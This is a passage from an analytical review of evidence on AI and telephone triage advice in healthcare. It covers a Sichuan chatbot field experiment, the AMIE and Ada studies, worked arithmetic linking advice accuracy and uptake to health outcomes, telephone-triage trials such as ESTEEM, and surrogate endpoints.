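The health workers rejected most of the unhelpful suggestions, but they rejected the helpful ones almost as often. Their review reduced the amount of advice accepted but hardly improved its quality, as measured against the physician's plan. That standard is imperfect, because a suggestion that differs from the plan could still be right.

Better notes would have solved only part of the problem. When the model received the treating physician's description of each patient instead of the health worker's, its suggestions about tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's.

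The Kenyan and Nigerian results suggest different remedies. In the Kenyan trial, nearly all the red alerts were sound, so the clinics would probably benefit if clinicians followed more of them. In Nigeria, about a third of the suggestions pointed away from the physician's plan, so clinicians who followed more of them would have acted on more bad advice as well as more good advice. The Kenyan figures cover only the most serious alerts, while the Nigerian ones cover every suggested change, which may explain much of the difference.

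### Emergency nurses and a triage tool

The African studies were mostly about diagnosis and treatment. A tool in three American emergency departments deals directly with triage, though it is not a language model. It uses machine learning to predict whether a patient will need intensive care, emergency surgery or admission, or will die in hospital. It bases the prediction on facts such as age, vital signs, main complaint and existing medical problems. It then suggests an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5, with a short explanation, and the nurse decides whether to accept the recommendation.

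In *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, Levin, Steinhart and colleagues used data from their earlier evaluation to compare the 180 days before and after each department introduced the tool, between 2021 and 2023. The share of patients in the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the share in the middle level fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. Patients in the least urgent levels can often go to a fast-track area, where staff treat them without a bed. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and the team attributes about 16 minutes of that drop to the tool. The departments also handled 9.6% more visits.

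Here the nurse can carry out the recommendation immediately by sending the patient to a different part of the department. This may be why the tool seems to have changed what happened to patients more clearly than advice given to people at home usually does.

But the departments had no comparison group, and a lot else changed in hospitals during those pandemic years. Shorter stays also don't necessarily mean better health. Moving patients to less urgent levels is good if nurses had been rating their cases as too urgent, but dangerous if some were seriously ill. Four of the eight authors worked for Danaher Diagnostics or Radiometer, both diagnostics companies.

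It is also unclear how much nurses' judgement adds to such a tool's predictions. In a 2025 study by Nover and colleagues, which epocrates summarises, nurses correctly predicted whether a patient would be admitted 81.6% of the time, and a machine-learning model did so 85.4% of the time. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve accuracy. However, the study tested only predictions of admission. Nurses also take the measurements that such tools rely on, and can respond if a patient gets worse in the waiting room.

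### How the two kinds of decision compare

The table compares patient-mediated and clinician-mediated decisions. It leaves out mixed cases, such as the Chinese hospital experiment by Chen and colleagues.

| | Patient-mediated decision | Clinician-mediated decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who supplies the information | The patient, from what they feel, remember and think worth mentioning | The clinician, from questions, an examination and test results |
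| Who can override the advice | The patient, usually without medical training | The clinician, though the patient can still refuse care |
| Who carries out the disposition | The patient, who has to arrange the care and get there | The clinician, who can treat, refer or admit, though the patient has to cooperate |
| What studies usually measure | The model's accuracy on vignettes, and what people choose, intend or say they did | Ratings of notes and plans, whether clinicians followed the advice, and sometimes patient outcomes |

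## When patients bring the model's advice to a doctor

Many people consult a chatbot as well as a doctor. Someone with stomach pain might ask a chatbot about it the evening before an appointment. The doctor decides on tests and medicines, but only the patient has read the chatbot's advice. The advice can therefore affect the treatment only through what the patient tells the doctor, asks for, accepts or refuses.

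Chen and colleagues studied this situation in their field experiment at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China. Consultations there last about nine minutes, and patients book directly with a specialist. Farmers made up 44% of the patients, and the researchers expected few of them to be using AI already.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers first randomly assigned 117 of 179 doctors to an exposed group and the other 62 to an unexposed group. Then, between 2 June and 3 July 2025, each online booking with an exposed doctor had a 50% chance of generating a personal chatbot link, usually sent about a day before the visit. Patients of unexposed doctors never got a link.

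Patients with a link made 5,828 visits, and patients without one made 5,838 visits to the same doctors, so comparing the two groups shows the link's effect. This comparison would have understated the effect if doctors who kept meeting chatbot users had started prescribing less to everybody. Chen and colleagues checked for this using 6,010 visits to doctors who weren't exposed to chatbot users. They found no sign of it, as patients without a link got similar care from both groups of doctors.

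Patients used the chatbot before 998 of the 5,828 visits, or 17.1%. Men, people in formal employment and first-time visitors were more likely to use it, and use fell by about six percentage points for every ten years of age.

Patients given a link to the chatbot missed appointments about as often as those without one, and 6.6% of appointments were missed overall. But these patients had already booked and paid, so the result doesn't show whether a chatbot would stop someone from booking.

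### What the chatbot told patients

The researchers analysed 1,192 exchanges, each made up of a patient's message and the chatbot's reply. Most conversations contained only one exchange. Two thirds of the messages described symptoms and asked what was causing them. Only 4% asked whether, when or where to see a doctor, so the experiment is mostly about how advice affects people who have already decided where to seek care.

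GPT-4o then classified the replies by whether they recommended a test or treatment and whether they cautioned against it.

| Topic | Replies that mentioned it | Of those, included a caution | Of those, recommended it without a caution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic tests | 58.2% | 3.3% | 94.5% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 11.0% | 90.8% | 3.8% |
| Antibiotics | 18.2% | 87.6% | 7.8% |
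| Other medicines | 58.9% | 69.7% | 19.1% |

Patients themselves brought up tests in only 8.5% of their messages, and medicines other than antibiotics and traditional remedies in only 11.4%.

Chen and colleagues think the difference comes from developers' fear of liability. People might blame a developer if its model recommended a drug that harmed them, but patients and the health system pay for an unnecessary scan. To see whether other models behave the same way, the researchers gave patients' opening messages to six others, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. When these models mentioned a test, each recommended it without a caution at least 92% of the time. For medicines, the rate ranged from 10% to 56% across models. The researchers take this variation as evidence that developers' choices, rather than medical knowledge, determine how cautious a model is.

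That explanation is plausible, but the logs aren't enough to confirm it. They show the direction of the advice much more clearly than the reason for it. A blood test has few side effects to warn about, and telling people not to take antibiotics without seeing a doctor is ordinary good advice. The scores also depend on the classification rules. A reply that listed tests and their purposes counted as recommending them, and GPT-4o got one of the higher scores for medicines partly because it often wrote that "the doctor may prescribe" something.

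### What happened at the visit

Doctors prescribed less and ordered more tests for patients with a link, in line with the chatbot's advice. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

| Outcome of the visit | Average rate | Effect of offering the chatbot | Estimated effect among users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 | −26.7 |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 18% | −2.2 | −12.9 |
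| Antibiotics | 13% | −1.5 | −8.9 |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 | +16.1 |
| Return to the hospital within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 | −7.0 |

The results for overall prescriptions and for tests are the most reliable. Some patients came more than once and had a link for one visit but not another, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only each patient's first visit. Prescriptions still fell by 3.7 points and tests still rose by 3.6, but the fall in antibiotics in this analysis could have been due to chance.

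The evidence that return visits fell is weak. The drop was only marginally significant in the main analysis, and not even marginally significant when the researchers allowed for similarities among patients of the same doctor. Spending on medicines fell a little and spending on tests may have risen, so total spending did not clearly change.

### The effect of the offer and the effect among users

The third column of the table shows intention-to-treat effects, which are the differences in outcomes between everyone offered a tool and everyone not offered it, whether or not they used it. A hospital manager can use them to estimate what would happen if the hospital sent out the links. They don't show how much the chatbot changed the treatment of the patients who used it, because five in six patients with a link did not use the chatbot.

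Chen and colleagues relied on the random offer because comparing users with non-users would have been misleading. Users were younger and more often on a first visit, so they would probably have received different prescriptions anyway.

Imagine 1,000 patients with a link and 1,000 without one. In the group with the link, 46 fewer people leave with a prescription, and 171 people use the chatbot. If the link makes no difference to the 829 who ignore it, all 46 of the missing prescriptions must belong to the 171 users. That is 27% of them. In general:

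effect among users = effect of the offer ÷ share of people who used the tool because of the offer

Here, 4.6 ÷ 0.171 is about 27 percentage points. The plausible range is roughly 19 to 34.

The division is valid only if the offer was random, which the researchers ensured, and the share in the formula is right. Each link worked for one appointment and then expired, so patients without one should have had no access, and the full 17.1% counts as the increase in use. If 5% of those patients had used the tool anyway, the offer would have raised use by only about 12 points, and the estimated effect among users would be 38 points.

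Another assumption is that one patient's link does not change another patient's care. The comparison with unexposed doctors supports this.

The most doubtful assumption is that the offer had no effect on people who ignored the chatbot. The hospital sent patients a separate message encouraging them to use it. Someone who read the message but ignored the link might have asked a different chatbot or thought harder about what to ask the doctor. If this lowered prescribing by one percentage point among the 829 non-users, they would account for about eight of the 46 missing prescriptions, and the effect among users would be 22 points rather than 27.

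An effect of 27 points is also surprisingly large for a conversation that usually consisted of a single reply. It may be this large because patients told their doctors about the conversation, as 81% of the chatbot users who answered a survey said they had. But the estimate would also be large if the offer affected some people who didn't use the chatbot.

Even if every assumption holds, the 27-point estimate applies only to people who chose to use the chatbot when they had the chance. The other 83% were older on average and might have responded differently. The 87% prescribing rate is an average over all visits, and users might have had a lower rate to begin with, so the result doesn't mean that prescribing among users fell from 87% to 60%.

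For the same reason, nobody can calculate exactly how the effect of the offer would change if more people used the chatbot. It would probably grow if half of patients did, but the new users would be like the patients in Sichuan who ignored the link. The 4.6-point estimate is a safer guide for a hospital that expects similar uptake.

### Why the effect depended on the doctor

After the experiment, Chen and colleagues asked doctors how they felt about medical knowledge that patients get elsewhere, and whether patients should closely follow doctors' recommendations. The table shows the effect of offering the chatbot, in percentage points, for doctors with different views.

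| Doctor's view | Any prescription | Any test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finds patients' outside knowledge very helpful | −10.4 | +9.4 |
| Finds it less helpful | −3.5 | +0.7 |
| Strongly agrees that patients should closely follow recommendations | −3.2 | +1.5 |
| Agrees less strongly, or disagrees | −6.8 | +4.6 |

The chatbot's advice could reach the doctor only through the patient. If the person with stomach pain says they would prefer a test to more tablets, a doctor who welcomes patients' ideas may agree, but one who expects patients to follow orders may prescribe the tablets anyway.

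Doctors' views made more difference to testing than to prescribing. Nearly all of the increase in tests came from doctors who found outside knowledge very helpful. Prescribing fell even among doctors who felt strongly that patients should follow their recommendations, but only about half as much as among other doctors. The doctors gave their views after a month in which many had met chatbot users, which may have influenced their answers.

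Doctors' prescribing habits before the experiment also mattered. Use of traditional Chinese medicine fell by 2.8 points among doctors who had prescribed it more than most of their department, and by 0.5 points among the rest, who had less room to cut back. The pattern was similar for antibiotics.

Doctors might also order more tests to protect themselves when a patient seems well informed and ready to complain. Chen and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they consider it less likely because the increase was largest among doctors who welcomed patients' input.

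### Less willingness to comply with the doctor

Among patients who answered the survey after the visit, about 84.5% of those with a link said they would fully comply with the doctor's advice, compared with 90% of those without one. Adjusting for the doctor and the patient's characteristics reduced the difference to about four percentage points.

Only 13% of patients answered the survey, and those with a link were less likely to answer. The hospital's records cover everyone, and they show no clear difference in whether patients bought the medicines or completed the tests the doctor ordered. A person can buy tablets and not take them, so the records don't prove the survey was wrong. But they suggest that any change in behaviour was smaller than the change in stated intentions.

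Patients with a link were less likely than those without one to say that communication had been very smooth, while exposed doctors were somewhat more likely than unexposed ones to say so. Exposed doctors were also somewhat more likely to say that their patients described symptoms very clearly, but less likely to call them very compliant. Only 171 doctors answered, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

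Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons for the drop in intended compliance. Patients who already have an explanation of their symptoms may be less ready to accept the doctor's word. They may expect a fuller discussion than nine minutes allows. Doctors may also be less polite to patients who seem knowledgeable, as an earlier Chinese study with actors playing patients found. There may be a simpler reason as well. Someone who has just read a warning about a medicine's side effects has a new reason to hesitate before taking it. (Cost and distance are unlikely to explain the difference, because the researchers assigned the links at random.)

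### Whether patients were better off

Chen and colleagues decline to say whether the chatbot helped patients overall. Doctors in China are known to overprescribe antibiotics, so some patients were probably better off without them. But nobody checked which patients had needed the antibiotics they didn't get. Going without antibiotics is dangerous for a patient with bacterial pneumonia, but it would count as one fewer prescription, just as it would for a patient with a cold who was better off without them.

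The extra tests are just as hard to judge. One might find a disease the doctor would have missed, while another might cost a farmer a day's income and find nothing. Patients who comply less could avoid a useless treatment or miss a necessary one.

Return visits were the outcome closest to health, but a patient who did not come back to this hospital had not necessarily recovered. The patient survey covered satisfaction, communication and compliance, but not recovery.

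The researchers also looked at the same patients' visits between October and December 2025. Patients who had received a link at their first visit were about as likely as the others to return to the hospital. The difference in prescribing had disappeared, but their visits were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a test, a result that was only marginally significant. If it is real, one conversation may have made some people more inclined to ask for tests, or introduced them to AI tools they kept using.

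### A chatbot that also reports to the doctor

In Sichuan, the doctor had to rely on the patient's account of the chatbot's advice. Between April and November 2025, a clinic in Boston instead sent doctors the transcript of each patient's conversation with AMIE, Google's history-taking chatbot built on its Gemini 2.5 models, along with a summary and a list of possible diagnoses. AMIE interviewed patients up to five days before an urgent appointment and gave them the same list to discuss at the visit. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 98 patients who completed both the conversation and the visit.

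AMIE's list included the final diagnosis for 90% of the patients. The diagnosis was in the top three for 75% and first for 56%. The researchers took the final diagnosis from each patient's records eight weeks after the visit, but many of the doctors had read AMIE's list before making their own diagnosis. If a doctor adopted a suggestion from the list, AMIE would appear right even if the suggestion was wrong. This is a particular concern for the 52 patients whose diagnosis had not been confirmed by a test.

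Physicians who did not know the source of each plan rated AMIE's plans for tests and treatment about as safe and appropriate as the doctors' plans, but found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. The researchers never showed AMIE's plans to the patients or the doctors, so these ratings don't show how the plans would have affected care.

The doctors returned surveys for 60 visits and had read the transcript or summary before 44 of them. They found it helpful in 75% of those 44 visits and thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did in 57%. The study does not show whether they prescribed less, ordered more tests or made better decisions as a result.

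The published version appeared in *The Lancet* in October 2026. Google, whose parent company paid for the research, announced it in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). Some doctors said in interviews that patients arrived better prepared and that rapport developed faster. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show that AMIE was the reason. In the Sichuan study, which had a comparison group, patients with access to the chatbot rated communication as less smooth.

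Differences between the two studies might explain this. Sending the transcript to the doctor may prevent misunderstandings. The Boston patients had also volunteered and received $25 or $50 to take part, and the doctor supervising each conversation talked to the patient afterwards.

The supervision also limits what the study can show about triage. Clinic staff had already excluded patients who needed emergency care, and nobody went to an emergency department because of AMIE's advice. In a preprint of the study, Brodeur and colleagues describe three times when the supervising doctor spoke up to correct or add something. One was to rule out a possible emergency, and another was to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, help that an unsupervised patient would not have had.

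Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that a doctor later rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because the chatbot, AMIE, had listed a possible cancer and made the patient anxious. In the published version of the study, the researchers say the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". The president of the Royal College of GPs called for larger, independent studies of whether such tools improve patients' outcomes.

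### A chatbot that does part of the doctor's work

*An LLM Chatbot to Facilitate Primary-to-Specialist Care Transitions* (Tao and colleagues, 2026) is a randomised trial of a chatbot that took patients' histories before they saw a specialist, suggested preliminary diagnoses and ordered tests. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of the results, the chatbot shortened consultations, improved care coordination and left patients more satisfied.

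Patients in Sichuan, by contrast, were if anything less satisfied when they had access to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues point out that Tao's chatbot did part of the specialist's work, while theirs gave patients information. A finished history makes the specialist's job easier, but a patient who arrives with doubts about the usual medicine may make it harder.

Chen and colleagues cite results from the trial on how care was delivered and how patients felt about it, but none on patients' health. A shorter consultation might mean that the chatbot had already asked the routine questions, or that the specialist relied on the history the chatbot took and missed something.

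### A symptom checker in emergency care

Patients' own reports of whether a tool helped them can differ from the results of a randomised comparison. Schmieding's *Impact of a Symptom Checker App on Patient-Physician Interaction* reports a trial of Ada, the symptom checker used in the German vignette trial and the Portuguese study. The researchers recruited walk-in patients with less urgent problems at two emergency departments and an out-of-hours practice in Berlin between April 2022 and January 2023. They randomly assigned these patients either to use Ada before seeing the doctor or to receive usual care.

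Among the 363 patients in the main analysis, satisfaction with the doctor averaged 78.5 with Ada and 80.8 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Anxiety did not clearly differ either. Yet 40% of Ada users said it had improved their interaction with the doctor, and only 2% said it had made the interaction worse. If the researchers had asked only the users, as the Boston study did, they might have concluded that Ada helped.

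The trial also found no sign that Ada made patients more likely to challenge their doctors. Doctors reported that a patient had questioned their authority in 1.1% of consultations with Ada and 2.2% without it. This does not necessarily contradict the lower intended compliance in Sichuan, because a patient can agree with a doctor in the consultation and still decide not to follow the advice.

Schmieding and colleagues chose not to study whether Ada could direct patients to a more suitable place for care, and the patients used it only after they had arrived.

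## How accuracy, following and severity combine into health outcomes

A tool can do less good than a less accurate one if fewer people act on its advice. Simple arithmetic shows when this happens, and why a tool can improve thousands of decisions with almost no measurable effect on anyone's health.

### The simplest case

Suppose that each user has one right choice, such as going to hospital with a sudden severe headache or staying at home with a cold. Three probabilities then matter:

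- *a* is the chance that the advice is right.
- *f* is the chance that the person lets the advice decide.
- *q* is the chance that the person would have chosen rightly without advice.

People who let the advice decide are right with probability *a*, and everyone else is right with probability *q*:

share acting rightly = fa + (1 − f)q

Without the tool, the share would be *q*. Subtracting *q* gives the gain:

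gain = f(a − q)

The table compares two tools, using invented numbers.

| | More accurate tool | Less accurate tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice is right (*a*) | 90% | 80% |
| People let it decide (*f*) | 50% | 80% |
| People would be right without it (*q*) | 45% | 45% |
| People act rightly | 67.5% | 73% |
| Gain over no advice | 22.5 points | 28 points |

The less accurate tool does more good, and would do so as long as more than about 64% of people let it decide.

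The gain also depends on how well people would manage alone. In the 2025 review by Kopka and colleagues, the accuracy ranges of laypeople and LLMs overlapped. If a model is right 65% of the time and its users would have been right 55% of the time, the gain cannot exceed 10 percentage points even if everyone follows every recommendation.

A survey would find a following rate higher than *f*, because it would also count people whose existing plans matched the advice. Suppose there are only two levels of care. Out of every 100 people, 50 let the more accurate tool decide, and the plans of another 23 match its advice by chance, so the survey would find a rate of 73%.

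### When people follow good and bad advice at different rates

The formula assumes that people are equally likely to follow right and wrong advice. The next table drops that assumption by sorting 1,000 users of the less accurate tool by what they had planned to do. It assumes that the tool's advice is equally likely to be right whatever the person had planned.

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
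| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan was right | 360 | 90 |
| Plan was wrong | 440 | 110 |

Advice can't turn a wrong choice into a right one, or the reverse, for the 360 people whose plan and advice were both right or the 110 for whom both were wrong. It can create a right plan only among the 440, and undo one only among the 90. If *s* is the share of the 440 who switch to the advice, and *t* the share of the 90 who do, then:

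gain = right plans created − right plans undone = a(1 − q)s − (1 − a)qt

If 80% switch in both groups, the advice creates 352 right plans and undoes 72, a net gain of 280 per 1,000, or the same 28 points as before. Whenever *s* and *t* both equal *f*, the formula reduces to f(a − q).

Different patterns of switching can produce the same gain. Suppose that 70% of the 440 switch but only 30% of the 90 do. The advice would then lead 308 people to a right plan and 27 away from one, for a net gain of 281. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out that, when people work with AI in general, the same improvement in accuracy can come from accepting correct advice more often or from telling correct and incorrect advice apart. The difference matters for safety because the first group of users abandoned 72 right plans and the second only 27.

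Researchers therefore need to measure *s* and *t* separately. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) measures how often people switch answers when they are wrong and the AI is right, and how often they keep their answer when they are right and the AI is wrong. It leaves out cases in which the person and the AI already agreed, because those cases can't show whether the person relied on the AI.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes how to roughly estimate the acceptance rate when a study has a control group but never asked people for a first answer. Suppose 40% of people who haven't seen the AI's recommendation give a different answer from it, compared with 30% of people who have. The advice has then reduced disagreement by 10 of a possible 40 percentage points, so the estimated acceptance rate is 25%.

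People can be good at resisting wrong advice when they can check it. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study from law rather than health, people used an AI tool to review requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant does not respond. They caught most of the tool's mistakes and gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from its wrong ones. A patient at home has much less to check a chatbot's advice against. Readers in Shekar's experiment were about as willing to act on the AI's less accurate answers as on its accurate ones.

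The Nigerian health workers also had trouble telling good suggestions from bad. Per 100 patients, they followed 30 more helpful suggestions than unhelpful ones. If they had accepted every suggestion, the difference would have been 66. By this count, they would have done better to accept more advice, but the count gives every change equal weight.

### When more following does harm

If people follow right and wrong advice at the same rate, following the advice more often does harm whenever the tool is less accurate than they would be alone. For example, a tool that is right 60% of the time makes things worse for people who would have been right 70% of the time, and the harm grows the more often they follow it.

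More persuasive replies can also do harm if they mainly make people accept wrong advice. With the less accurate tool, 440 people stand to gain from switching and 90 stand to lose, so persuasion would do more harm than good only if it raised the acceptance rate for wrong advice about five times as much as the rate for right advice.

That seems unlikely for the average user, but a small number of dangerous cases may barely affect an average. Imagine that 20 of the 1,000 users have an emergency. The tool recognises only half of these emergencies, whereas 70% of these users would have gone to hospital without using it. For the other 980 users, the numbers are as before. The company then makes the replies more persuasive, and the share of people who let the tool decide rises from 50% to 80%. About 103 more people make the right choice about a minor complaint, and about one fewer makes the right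 choice in an emergency. The overall share of right decisions rises by ten percentage points, but someone may have died because of the change.

### From the right action to better health

Most complaints that people take to a chatbot or a telephone line are like a cold, which gets better whether the person stays in bed or goes to an emergency department. In these cases, correcting a wrong choice between the two saves time, money and worry but hardly changes the person's health. A few emergencies account for most of the serious harm that advice can prevent or cause.

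Suppose, in another invented example, that 10,000 people use a tool and 100 of them (1%) have a condition that needs prompt treatment. Without the tool, 20 of the 100 would die or suffer lasting damage. Because of the tool, 10 of the 100 go to hospital when they would otherwise have waited. The other 90 either would have gone anyway or stay at home despite the advice. Prompt treatment cuts the risk of death or lasting damage for those 10 from 20% to 10%.

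bad outcomes prevented = users × share with an emergency × share whose action changes × fall in risk

= 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 1

So 19 people have a bad outcome instead of 20. If the tool improves the other 9,900 users' decisions by 28 points, as in the first example, about 2,770 more people also make the right choice about a problem that would probably have gone away. Counting right decisions would make the tool look very successful, but the share of users seriously harmed would have fallen from 0.20% to 0.19%.

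If the tool also reassures 10 other people with emergencies who would otherwise have gone to hospital, and their risk rises from 10% to 20%, that adds one expected bad outcome and cancels the one prevented.

Increasing any factor in the formula would prevent more bad outcomes. For example, getting 20 people to hospital instead of 10 would prevent two bad outcomes. The tool can't control the fall in risk, which depends on the condition and on how quickly the hospital acts. Making the tool more accurate about colds would change none of these factors, although it could shorten the queue for people who are seriously ill.

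### How large a trial would have to be

Suppose researchers randomly give the tool to 10,000 people and withhold it from another 10,000. They should expect 19 bad outcomes in the group with the tool and 20 in the group without it. But chance alone would make the two counts differ by five or more nearly half the time, even if neither group had the tool. So the group with the tool could easily have more bad outcomes even though the tool helps.

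A standard formula gives the size of trial needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% threshold. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the rates of bad outcomes in the two groups, then:

people per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The difference between the groups is squared, so a trial must be about four times as large to detect an effect half the size. The table applies the formula to the example and some variations on it.

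| Who takes part | Bad outcomes without the tool | Bad outcomes with the tool | People needed per group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All users | 0.20% | 0.19% | 3.1 million |
| All users, but the tool changes what 50 of the 100 do | 0.20% | 0.15% | 110,000 |
| Users with a symptom that signals an emergency in 10% of cases | 2.0% | 1.9% | 300,000 |
| Only people who have an emergency | 20% | 19% | 25,000 |

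The design in the last row is the most efficient, but researchers can't recruit people for having an emergency that nobody has recognised yet. They could recruit people with one worrying symptom, such as chest pain, though the result would apply only to that symptom.

These figures also assume that everyone in the first group uses the tool. If only 17% did, as in the Sichuan experiment, the intention-to-treat effect would be about a sixth as large. The trial in the first row would then need more than 100 million people per group.

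A real tool could have a larger effect than the one in the example, but the researchers who tested AI Consult in Kenya also estimated that they would need more than 100,000 patients.

### A year of calls in Wiltshire

No trial of an LLM that advises patients directly has come near these numbers. The closest evidence comes from telephone triage by nurses and doctors, where researchers have randomised thousands of patients and counted deaths.

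Lattimer, George and colleagues (1998), in *Safety and effectiveness of nurse telephone consultation*, studied a group of 55 GPs in Wiltshire, England, who shared the care of 97,000 patients outside office hours. For a year from January 1997, the researchers paired similar evenings and weekends and randomly chose one of each pair for experienced nurses to take the calls, using decision-support software. The nurses could give advice, pass the caller to a GP or call an ambulance. In the other periods, a receptionist passed every call to a GP.

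The nurses handled half their calls without involving a GP, and GPs made 23% fewer home visits. The table uses counts from *Telephone consultation and triage*, a review of telephone services by Bunn, Byrne and Kendall (2009).

| | Nurse periods | GP periods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calls | 7,184 | 7,308 |
| Deaths within seven days | 58 | 67 |
| Emergency admissions within three days | 428 | 507 |
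| Emergency department visits within three days | 412 | 398 |

Lattimer and colleagues wanted to show that the nurses were about as safe as the GPs, not that the nurses saved lives. They decided in advance to accept up to 25% more deaths as equivalent, which set the limit at 83 deaths in the nurse periods. There were 58, with a plausible range up to 75, so the researchers called the service safe.

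Bunn and colleagues considered the trial too small to settle the question of deaths, and the death counts support that view. The range up to 75 allows for chance in the nurse periods but treats the count from the GP periods as exact. If we allow for chance in both, the death rate with nurses could have been anywhere from about 38% lower to 25% higher than with GPs. If the two services were equally safe, a trial would need about 250 deaths in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 25% increase, and this trial had 125 in total.

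Most of those who died were also very old, with a median age of 83, and the researchers counted every death, whether or not better advice could have prevented it. Suppose better advice could have prevented 5 of 60 deaths under the GPs, and the nurses' mistakes doubled the preventable deaths to 10. Total deaths would have risen only from 60 to 65, well within the limit.

The fall in emergency admissions is easier to detect because admissions are much more common than deaths. *Cost analysis of nurse telephone consultation in out of hours primary care* (Lattimer, Sassi and colleagues, 2000) estimated that the nurse service would cost £81,237 a year and save £94,422 through fewer admissions. But the net effect on the health service ranged from a saving of about £132,000 a year in the best case to a loss of about £86,000 in the worst.

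Fewer admissions may not have meant better health. Most of the difference was in short stays, and the researchers suggest that nurses may have prevented unnecessary ones, sparing patients the risks of hospital treatment. The nurses may also have kept some people at home who needed a hospital. The researchers did not examine individual cases closely enough to find out, though there was no visible excess of deaths.

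A companion trial of overnight calls was too small to give a precise estimate of nurses' effect on deaths. It covered 223 calls, and two patients died in each group. According to Bunn and colleagues, that result is compatible with anything from three fewer to four more deaths per 100 calls with nurses.

### The ESTEEM trial

The largest randomised trial of telephone triage is ESTEEM, which Campbell, Fletcher and colleagues (2014) describe in *Telephone triage for management of same-day consultation requests in general practice*. Between 2011 and 2013 they randomly assigned 42 British general practices to one of three ways of handling phone requests for same-day appointments. In some practices a GP phoned the patient back, in others a nurse with decision-support software did, and the rest carried on as usual. The trial included 20,990 patients, and the researchers reviewed the medical notes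 of 16,211.

| | GP triage | Nurse triage | Usual care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contacts with care per person in 28 days | 2.65 | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Cost per person in 28 days | £75.21 | £75.68 | £75.41 |
| Deaths within 7 days | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Patients with an emergency admission within 7 days | 59 (1.1%) | 69 (1.3%) | 52 (0.9%) |
| Patients who went to an emergency department within 28 days | 171 (3.3%) | 156 (2.9%) | 166 (3.0%) |

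After adjustment, GP triage increased the number of contacts by 33% and nurse triage by 48%. Part of this increase arose because the triage call itself counted as a contact. Someone who spoke to a nurse and then saw a GP had two contacts, where usual care would have involved one. Face-to-face appointments with GPs fell by 39% with GP triage and 20% with nurse triage, but the cost of the calls cancelled out the savings.

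Other studies also suggest that telephone advice often adds to care rather than replacing it. Two of the studies that Bunn and colleagues reviewed found fewer appointments on the day of the call but more in the following weeks. *Evaluation of telephone first approach to demand management in English general practice* cites American evidence that most telephone consultations there add to patients' use of care and do not reduce costs. A chatbot is even easier to consult than a nurse, so it could have the same effect.

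The difference between five deaths with GP triage and one with usual care could be due to chance. If six deaths fell at random into two equal groups, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five. Two independent reviewers examined the circumstances of all eight deaths and found no connection with triage.

The result for emergency admissions is less certain. The odds of admission were 31% higher with nurse triage than with usual care, but the plausible range runs from 17% lower to about twice as high. Campbell and colleagues chose the sample size to measure contacts, not safety, and say they cannot rule out differences between the groups.

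Patients also rated their own health in a questionnaire four weeks after the call, and the ratings did not differ between the groups. We would expect this even if triage greatly helped or harmed a few people, because most problems that prompt a same-day request improve or settle within four weeks. Receptionists had also excluded people seeking emergency care, which removed many of the patients for whom the advice could have mattered most.

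Neither trial compared advice with no advice. The callers had already contacted a doctor's service, and the person advising them could arrange an appointment or bring in a GP. A chatbot advising someone at home has no such backup, so if it wrongly reassures them, it could do more harm than these nurses did. A chatbot could also do more good than the nurses if the person using it would not otherwise have called anyone.

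Even combined, the trials have too few participants. *Effects of Telephone Consultation on Safety, Service Use, Patient Satisfaction, and Workload* (Chair, Chien and colleagues, 2024) reviewed eight randomised trials with 40,002 participants, more than half of them from ESTEEM. None of the trials reported an increase in deaths, emergency visits or hospital admissions, but Chair and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as very low and did not conclude whether telephone consultation is safe. Detecting the one prevented outcome per 10,000 users in the invented example would take about 150 times as many participants as the eight trials had in total.

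## When a proxy measure can stand in for patients' health

A trial that counted deaths might need hundreds of thousands of people to show whether a chatbot's care advice helps, so researchers measure something more common or quicker to measure. A proxy measure is anything they measure in place of patients' health, such as a model's accuracy on vignettes or the share of people who choose the right level of care. A surrogate endpoint is a proxy that researchers measure in a trial's patients and use to infer how the treatment affected those patients' health.

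Drug trials have relied for decades on surrogate endpoints, such as blood pressure in place of heart disease and tumour growth in place of deaths from cancer. Weir and Taylor (2022) explain in *Informed decision‐making* that surrogates make trials smaller, quicker and cheaper, and that patients get new treatments sooner. But a treatment can improve a surrogate without improving health, and in one famous case the treatment killed people.

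### The heart drugs that raised deaths

People who have had a heart attack often get extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These extra beats are associated with a higher risk of death. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress them, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. It included only patients whose extra heartbeats a drug could suppress, and randomly assigned them to take the drug or a placebo. The drugs worked in every participant when judged by the surrogate alone.

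After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). Those are death rates of 8.3% and 3.5%, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (American College of Cardiology, 2010) reports that 90% of patients on the drugs were alive after a year, compared with 95% of those on placebo.

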